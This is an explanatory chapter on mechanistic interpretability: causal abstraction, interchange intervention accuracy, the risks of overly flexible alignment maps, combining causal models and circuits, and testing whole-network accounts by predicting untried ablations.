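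## From separate modules to one account of a network's abilities

A list of modules, however well tested, does not explain how a network does a task that needs several of them, such as an arithmetic problem posed in French. That takes an account of the network as a whole. It has to name the modules, give each one's role, and state how they connect and on which inputs the network uses them. It should also report how much behaviour it leaves unexplained. For the instruction "answer in French", an (invented) account might be:

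| Module | Role | Feeds into | Used when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early neurons | Source of the signal | Middle heads | The prompt asks for French |
| Middle heads | Router | Late neurons | The prompt asks for any language |
| Late neurons | Raise the scores of French words | Output | The answer is in French |
| Unexplained | The network still answers 8 per cent of prompts in French with all three ablated | | |

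The last column is easy to leave out, but in this example, a researcher who tested only prompts about French would mistake the middle heads for part of a French module.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction gives accounts of a network's abilities a common form. Researchers can read all of a network's weights and activations, so they already know every low-level causal fact about it, but nobody can understand the network at that level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a much simpler causal model describes the network faithfully. They express activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and circuit analysis in the same terms, so results from all these methods can be used to test a single causal model.

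An account of this kind has a causal model with a few variables and rules, and a map that assigns each variable to a part of the network. The test is the kind of swap used on the XOR network: the researcher takes a variable's value from another input, in the causal model and in the network alike, and compares the results. If $i$ is an intervention on the network $N$, $\omega(i)$ the matching intervention on the causal model $A$, and $\tau$ the translation from network states to values of the variables, the two match exactly when

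$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention in the chosen set.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. The network might first compute $P = X + Y$ and then $P + Z$, but it might also add the numbers in another order. Take the base input (2, 3, 4), whose sum is 9, and the source input (6, 1, 5), whose sum is 12. The researcher runs the network on the base input and gives one part its activation from the source input. The answer should then depend on what that part holds:

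| What the part holds | Its value on the source input | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 6 | 13 |
| $Y$ | 1 | 7 |
| $Z$ | 5 | 10 |
| $X+Y$ | 7 | 11 |
| $Y+Z$ | 6 | 8 |
| $X+Z$ | 11 | 14 |
| $X+Y+Z$ | 12 | 12 |

For $X+Y$, the 7 from the source is added to the 4 that remains from the base. The seven hypotheses each predict a different answer here, so a single swap can provide evidence against most of them.

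The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. Over a set $D$ of base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the predicted answer in 70 of 100 swaps, the score is 0.70.

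A part that does nothing will still score above zero, because the base and source sometimes have the same value of $P$. Their values match 6.7 per cent of the time for $X+Y$ with random inputs, but half the time for a variable with two equally common values, so a score of 0.70 would be much weaker evidence for that variable.

To find the part that corresponds to a variable, researchers usually fit a subspace. In distributed alignment search, they choose a number of dimensions and adjust a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix $R$, until swaps along them produce the outputs that the causal model predicts:

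$$h' = h_b + R^{\top}R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

The fit uses the causal model's answers as its target, so a good score on the pairs used for fitting means little.

### When the map does the work

The map has to be restricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that performs it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that would produce it. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order and gives correct answers on the task.

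The proof works because an activation unique to one input identifies that input. A sufficiently complicated map can then send the result of each swap to some activation that produces the required output. In the addition example, it would send the swapped state to any activation that yields 11. The map does the addition, and the network only has to be able to output 11.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. A flexible non-linear map matched this algorithm to language models with random weights in 100 per cent of swaps. It also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to have learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes a network that gives correct answers.

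Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where a variable is located. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (the objects match in both pairs or differ in both), linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. A claim that a variable is "in layer 1 but not layer 3" therefore depends on which maps are allowed.

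One reply is that a map should work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and report that their non-linear map for indirect objects failed, as a lookup table would, when the test sentences contained only new names. But their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so whether a map passes this test depends on how different the test inputs are.

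Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the objection to an older one from the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects run any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which class of maps is permitted. They want researchers to choose the class according to what they need from an explanation, above all generalisation and prediction. In earlier work on the same-or-different task, a search over sets of neurons found no match, but rotating the activations was enough to find one.

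Most researchers restrict themselves to rotations or other linear maps. This makes the test far harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and it is not a complete safeguard.

### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can pass the swap test with a variable that the network does not use. For example, sentences that begin "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both need the verb "is". Suppose one coordinate of the activations, $d$, records the subject's gender and has no effect on the verb. Another, $s$, controls the verb and gives "are" when positive. The man's sentence has the state $(d, s) = (-1, -1)$ and the woman's has $(1, -1)$.

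The same states can also be described with new coordinates, $u = d$ and $v = s - d$. The man's sentence becomes $(-1, 0)$ and the woman's $(1, -2)$. Swapping $u$ from the woman's sentence into the man's gives $(1, 0)$, which converts back to $d = 1$ and $s = 1$, so the network now writes "are". Only the new coordinates connect gender to the verb's number, but the swap makes gender appear to determine it. This happens even though the change of coordinates is mild, with a condition number of about 2.6.

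This case is harmless because nobody would propose that rule for English, but a second case is less harmless. A plausible causal model of two-digit addition adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries 1 when the ones digits sum to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change 91 to 81. Rotations failed to align the carry variable with Llama-3.1-8B, but the swaps worked well when Sutter and colleagues also allowed a free linear transformation of just two dimensions.

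Then they ablated those two dimensions. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. If the model used this subspace to carry, ablating it should have caused many wrong answers. Self-repair could hide some of the damage, as they acknowledge, but the geometry also suggests that the model doesn't use the subspace to carry. The direction that separates sums with and without a carry is at right angles to the one that changes the answer by ten. In a comparison with real subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could be aligned, and singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

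The carry variable passed the test that the researchers had used to find it and failed a different one.

### Several causal models for one network

A causal model may also fit only some inputs. In the three-number network, Pîslar and colleagues looked for each of the seven quantities in a 256-dimensional subspace at every layer. Up to layer 4, they could find $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was partly right. The hypothesis for $X+Y$ did better than those for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to $X$ but not $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

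The total scored perfectly at every layer, but it is a trivial hypothesis because swapping everything that affects the answer gives the source input's answer, whatever happens in between.

A score of 0.70 could mean that the causal model is right for 70 per cent of inputs, or that it is wrong about all of them in a way that often gives the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues pursue the first possibility by dividing the inputs among several causal models. For instance, a combined model could compute $X+Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3 and $Y+Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, without covering the remaining inputs.

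They build the division from the data instead of choosing a rule like this one. Each of the 1,000 possible inputs is a point in a graph, and the link between two inputs shows how many of the two possible swaps between them succeed under a given causal model. Starting with the best-connected inputs, they add inputs to a group for as long as the average success stays above a threshold. The causal model with the largest group keeps it, and the procedure repeats with the inputs that remain. Whatever is left goes to the trivial model. The strength of the combined model is its coverage,

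$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Coverage trades off against accuracy. A single causal model could cover as many inputs as a combination at an accuracy threshold of 0.8, but combinations covered more at thresholds of 0.9 and above. A second network was trained to evaluate short logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single causal models of this network covered half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination of two covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent.

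These gains result partly from how the procedure works. An extra causal model gives it another chance to place each input, and it selects inputs because their swaps succeed. It also counts only swaps between inputs in the same group, so with two groups of 500 inputs each, about half of all pairs would never enter the score. A list of inputs also does not by itself explain why the network treats them differently. A rule stated in advance, such as "when $X$ is at most 3", would predict which group a new input belongs to.

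Even so, coverage is a useful thing to report. It puts a number on the behaviour left unexplained, which a single average score hides.

### Joining circuits

Another way to build a larger account is to find one circuit per task and combine them. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tried this in *Circuit Compositions* with ten operations on symbol strings. Six act on a single string: copy it, echo its last symbol, repeat the whole string, reverse it, swap its first and last symbols, or shift the first symbol to the end. The other four join two strings or delete one of them. A 58-million-parameter transformer learned all ten. For each operation, the researchers trained a mask that keeps as few neuron activations as possible and holds the others at their average for that operation.

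The circuits kept between 13 per cent of the activations (copy) and 39 per cent (prepend, which puts the second string first). Most pairs had a Jaccard overlap of 0.20 to 0.30. The highest overlap was 0.46, between prepend and append, but these are the two largest circuits, and random sets of their sizes would overlap by about 0.22. Reverse and swap overlap by 0.42, well above the 0.09 or so expected by chance for circuits of their sizes.

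Circuits that overlapped heavily could not necessarily perform each other's tasks. The reverse circuit performed the swap operation correctly 1 per cent of the time, and the swap circuit reversed strings correctly 27 per cent of the time. The repeat and copy circuits overlapped by only 0.27, yet the repeat circuit copied strings with 90 per cent accuracy, while the copy circuit never repeated one correctly.

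Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. The results for two pairs, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| Reverse circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat and reverse joined | 80 | 78 | 69 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
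| Swap circuit | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
| Swap and reverse joined | 57 | 2 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 33 |

The joined repeat and reverse circuits can echo, which neither could do well alone. The network may build echo out of the other two operations, or the joined circuit may simply contain enough of the full network's echo circuit. The reported overlaps imply that it contains at least half. Joining the repeat circuit with an equally large set of other neurons would help to tell these explanations apart.

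The losses from joining circuits are more surprising than the gain. The reverse circuit alone reverses strings with 96 per cent accuracy. Adding the repeat circuit lowers this to 10 per cent, and restoring the rest of the network raises it to 99 per cent. This may be partly because the joined circuit holds the excluded neurons at their average values for the repeat task, not the reverse task. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that joining circuits moves the activations towards those of a different task. In both explanations, a circuit's behaviour depends on the rest of the network, so adding up circuits that work alone cannot give an account of the whole network.

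### Why the effects of modules need not add up

The same problem arises when researchers remove modules. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the accuracy lost without module A and without module B, and $L_{AB}$ the accuracy lost without both. Their interaction is

$$I = L_A + L_B - L_{AB}.$$

Suppose that A is a French module and B an arithmetic module, and that some third task can use either. The (invented) losses in percentage points are:

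| Task | Without A | Without B | Sum | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French sentences | 60 | 4 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Arithmetic problems in French | 60 | 55 | 115 | 62 | +53 |
| Task that can use either module | 5 | 5 | 10 | 60 | −50 |

The arithmetic problems need both modules. Removing either one leaves little accuracy, so the losses from removing each separately add up to 115 points, which is more than the intact network's accuracy. In the last row, each module can compensate for the loss of the other.

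The choice of measure can also create an interaction. In the easy grammar task from earlier, the right answer leads by a margin of between 1 and 5. If removing either of two modules alone lowers every margin by 1, accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Removing both lowers every margin by 2 and accuracy by 25 points. The modules therefore interact when the measure is accuracy, even though their effects on the margins add exactly.

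In the bracket example from parameter decomposition, removing the two subcomponents separately lowers the probability of ">" by a total of 0.69, but removing both together lowers it by only 0.50, as if they interacted strongly. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the separate losses are 1.9 and 1.3 and the joint loss is 3.2, so the two effects simply add. It therefore makes sense to look for interactions in logits or log-odds first, and to be suspicious of any that appear only in accuracy.

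### Dividing up a whole model

Some researchers try to partition an entire model at once, without starting from chosen tasks. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, responded to a varied set of texts. They then sorted the neurons and the texts together into $K$ groups, so that each group of neurons $U_k$ has its own group of texts $S_k$. The search maximises the product of two quantities:

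$$\xi = \frac{\sum_k \sum_{i\in U_k,\, j\in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k||S_k|}, \qquad B = \frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the average size of neuron $i$'s normalised activation on text $j$. The first quantity rewards strong activity within groups, and the second rewards groups of similar size.

With ten groups in the 3-billion-parameter model, the texts suggested labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 groups, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. A simple classifier using only the average activity of 15 groups assigned new texts to their categories with about 82 per cent accuracy in the largest model, compared with 79 per cent for groups from a standard clustering method.

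All this evidence is correlational. Yu and colleagues show that certain neurons are active on mathematical texts, but report no ablation to test whether the model needs them for mathematics. The classifier works like a probe, and the search was designed to produce the strong activity within groups.

The group sizes are also weak evidence about the model, because the search strongly favours equal groups. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two equal groups have $B = 2{,}500$, while a 90–10 split of both has $B \approx 198$. The uneven split would need about 13 times as much activity within groups for the search to choose it. Every neuron must also belong to exactly one group, so the method cannot represent neurons that serve several groups or neurons that have no particular function.

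Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, partition weights instead, treating each weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one layer, as a unit. They studied three Llama-family models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used ChatGPT to list the skills required by questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they pruned the model and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They then multiplied the table of skills per dataset by the table of remaining weights per dataset to link skills to matrices, and used a clustering algorithm to group matrices that share skills.

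The groups had distinct mixtures of skills, but when Bhandari and colleagues clustered the skills by the matrices they shared, the clusters did not match standard categories such as memory or language. Their method links skills to matrices through datasets, so if every dataset that requires arithmetic also requires reading, the two skills will get nearly the same matrices, even if the model handles them separately.

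Unlike Yu and colleagues, they tested their partition with an intervention. If a group of matrices supports certain skills, training only that group on those skills might work better than training other matrices. Training that group changed the weights more than training a random set of the same size, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Training all the matrices worked best.

| Evidence | Kind |
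|---|---|
| Neurons active on the same texts (Yu and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Category of a new text predicted from group activity (Yu and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Skills listed for each question (Bhandari and colleagues) | Labels from another model, with no measurement of this one |
| Accuracy after pruning for a dataset (Bhandari and colleagues) | Causal, but pruning changes many matrices at once |
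| Groups of matrices that share skills (Bhandari and colleagues) | Correlational |
| Training one group compared with a random set (Bhandari and colleagues) | Causal |

The failed training test is evidence against using the partition to decide what to train. It is weaker evidence against the partition as a description of where skills are, because training can often install a behaviour in parts of a network that did not previously support it. Ablating each group and measuring all the skills would test that description more directly, and the same experiment would suit the neuron groups in Qwen.

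### Predicting interventions that nobody has tried

The strongest test of an account is whether researchers can use it to predict the result of an intervention that was not used to build it. Ten modules form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs, so researchers will rarely test them all. If an account only lists the effects of single ablations, researchers have no reason to predict anything but the sum of those effects when they ablate several modules together. An account that also describes the modules' roles and connections should allow better predictions, because it specifies which modules depend on each other and which can replace each other.

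How much better is easy to measure. If $L$ is the observed loss for a combination, $\hat L$ the loss that the account predicts and $L_0$ the sum of the single losses (capped at the accuracy available), then

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum (L-\hat L)^2}{\sum (L-L_0)^2}$$

is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an account that does no better than addition. For the three tasks in the interaction table, where the intact accuracy on arithmetic problems in French is 80 per cent, addition predicts losses of 64, 80 and 10 points. Suppose that the account had predicted 62, 60 and 50. The observed losses are 64, 62 and 60, so its score is $1 - 108/2824 = 0.96$.

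Predicting the effect of an edit or a swap is harder than predicting the effect of damage, because many faults lower accuracy but few produce a particular wrong answer. Suppose single swaps in the addition network have identified one part that holds $X+Y$ and another that holds $Z$. While the network runs on (2, 3, 4), we replace the first part's activation with its activation from (6, 1, 5), and the second part's with its activation from (1, 1, 9). If the account is right, the network should output $7 + 9 = 16$, which is not the sum of any of the three inputs. Pîslar and colleagues swapped one variable at a time, so a double swap would be a new test of their causal models.

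Two incompatible accounts may still pass the same tests, as the two algorithms for XOR did. In that case, the most useful intervention is one for which the accounts predict different results. Hand edits and model merging can also serve as tests if researchers write down the expected side effects beforehand.

Wrong predictions also help researchers decide what to test next. If removing two modules together does much more damage than the account predicts, each may compensate for the loss of the other in a way the account omits. If it does much less damage than predicted, one module may affect the output only through the other, which path patching between them can test.
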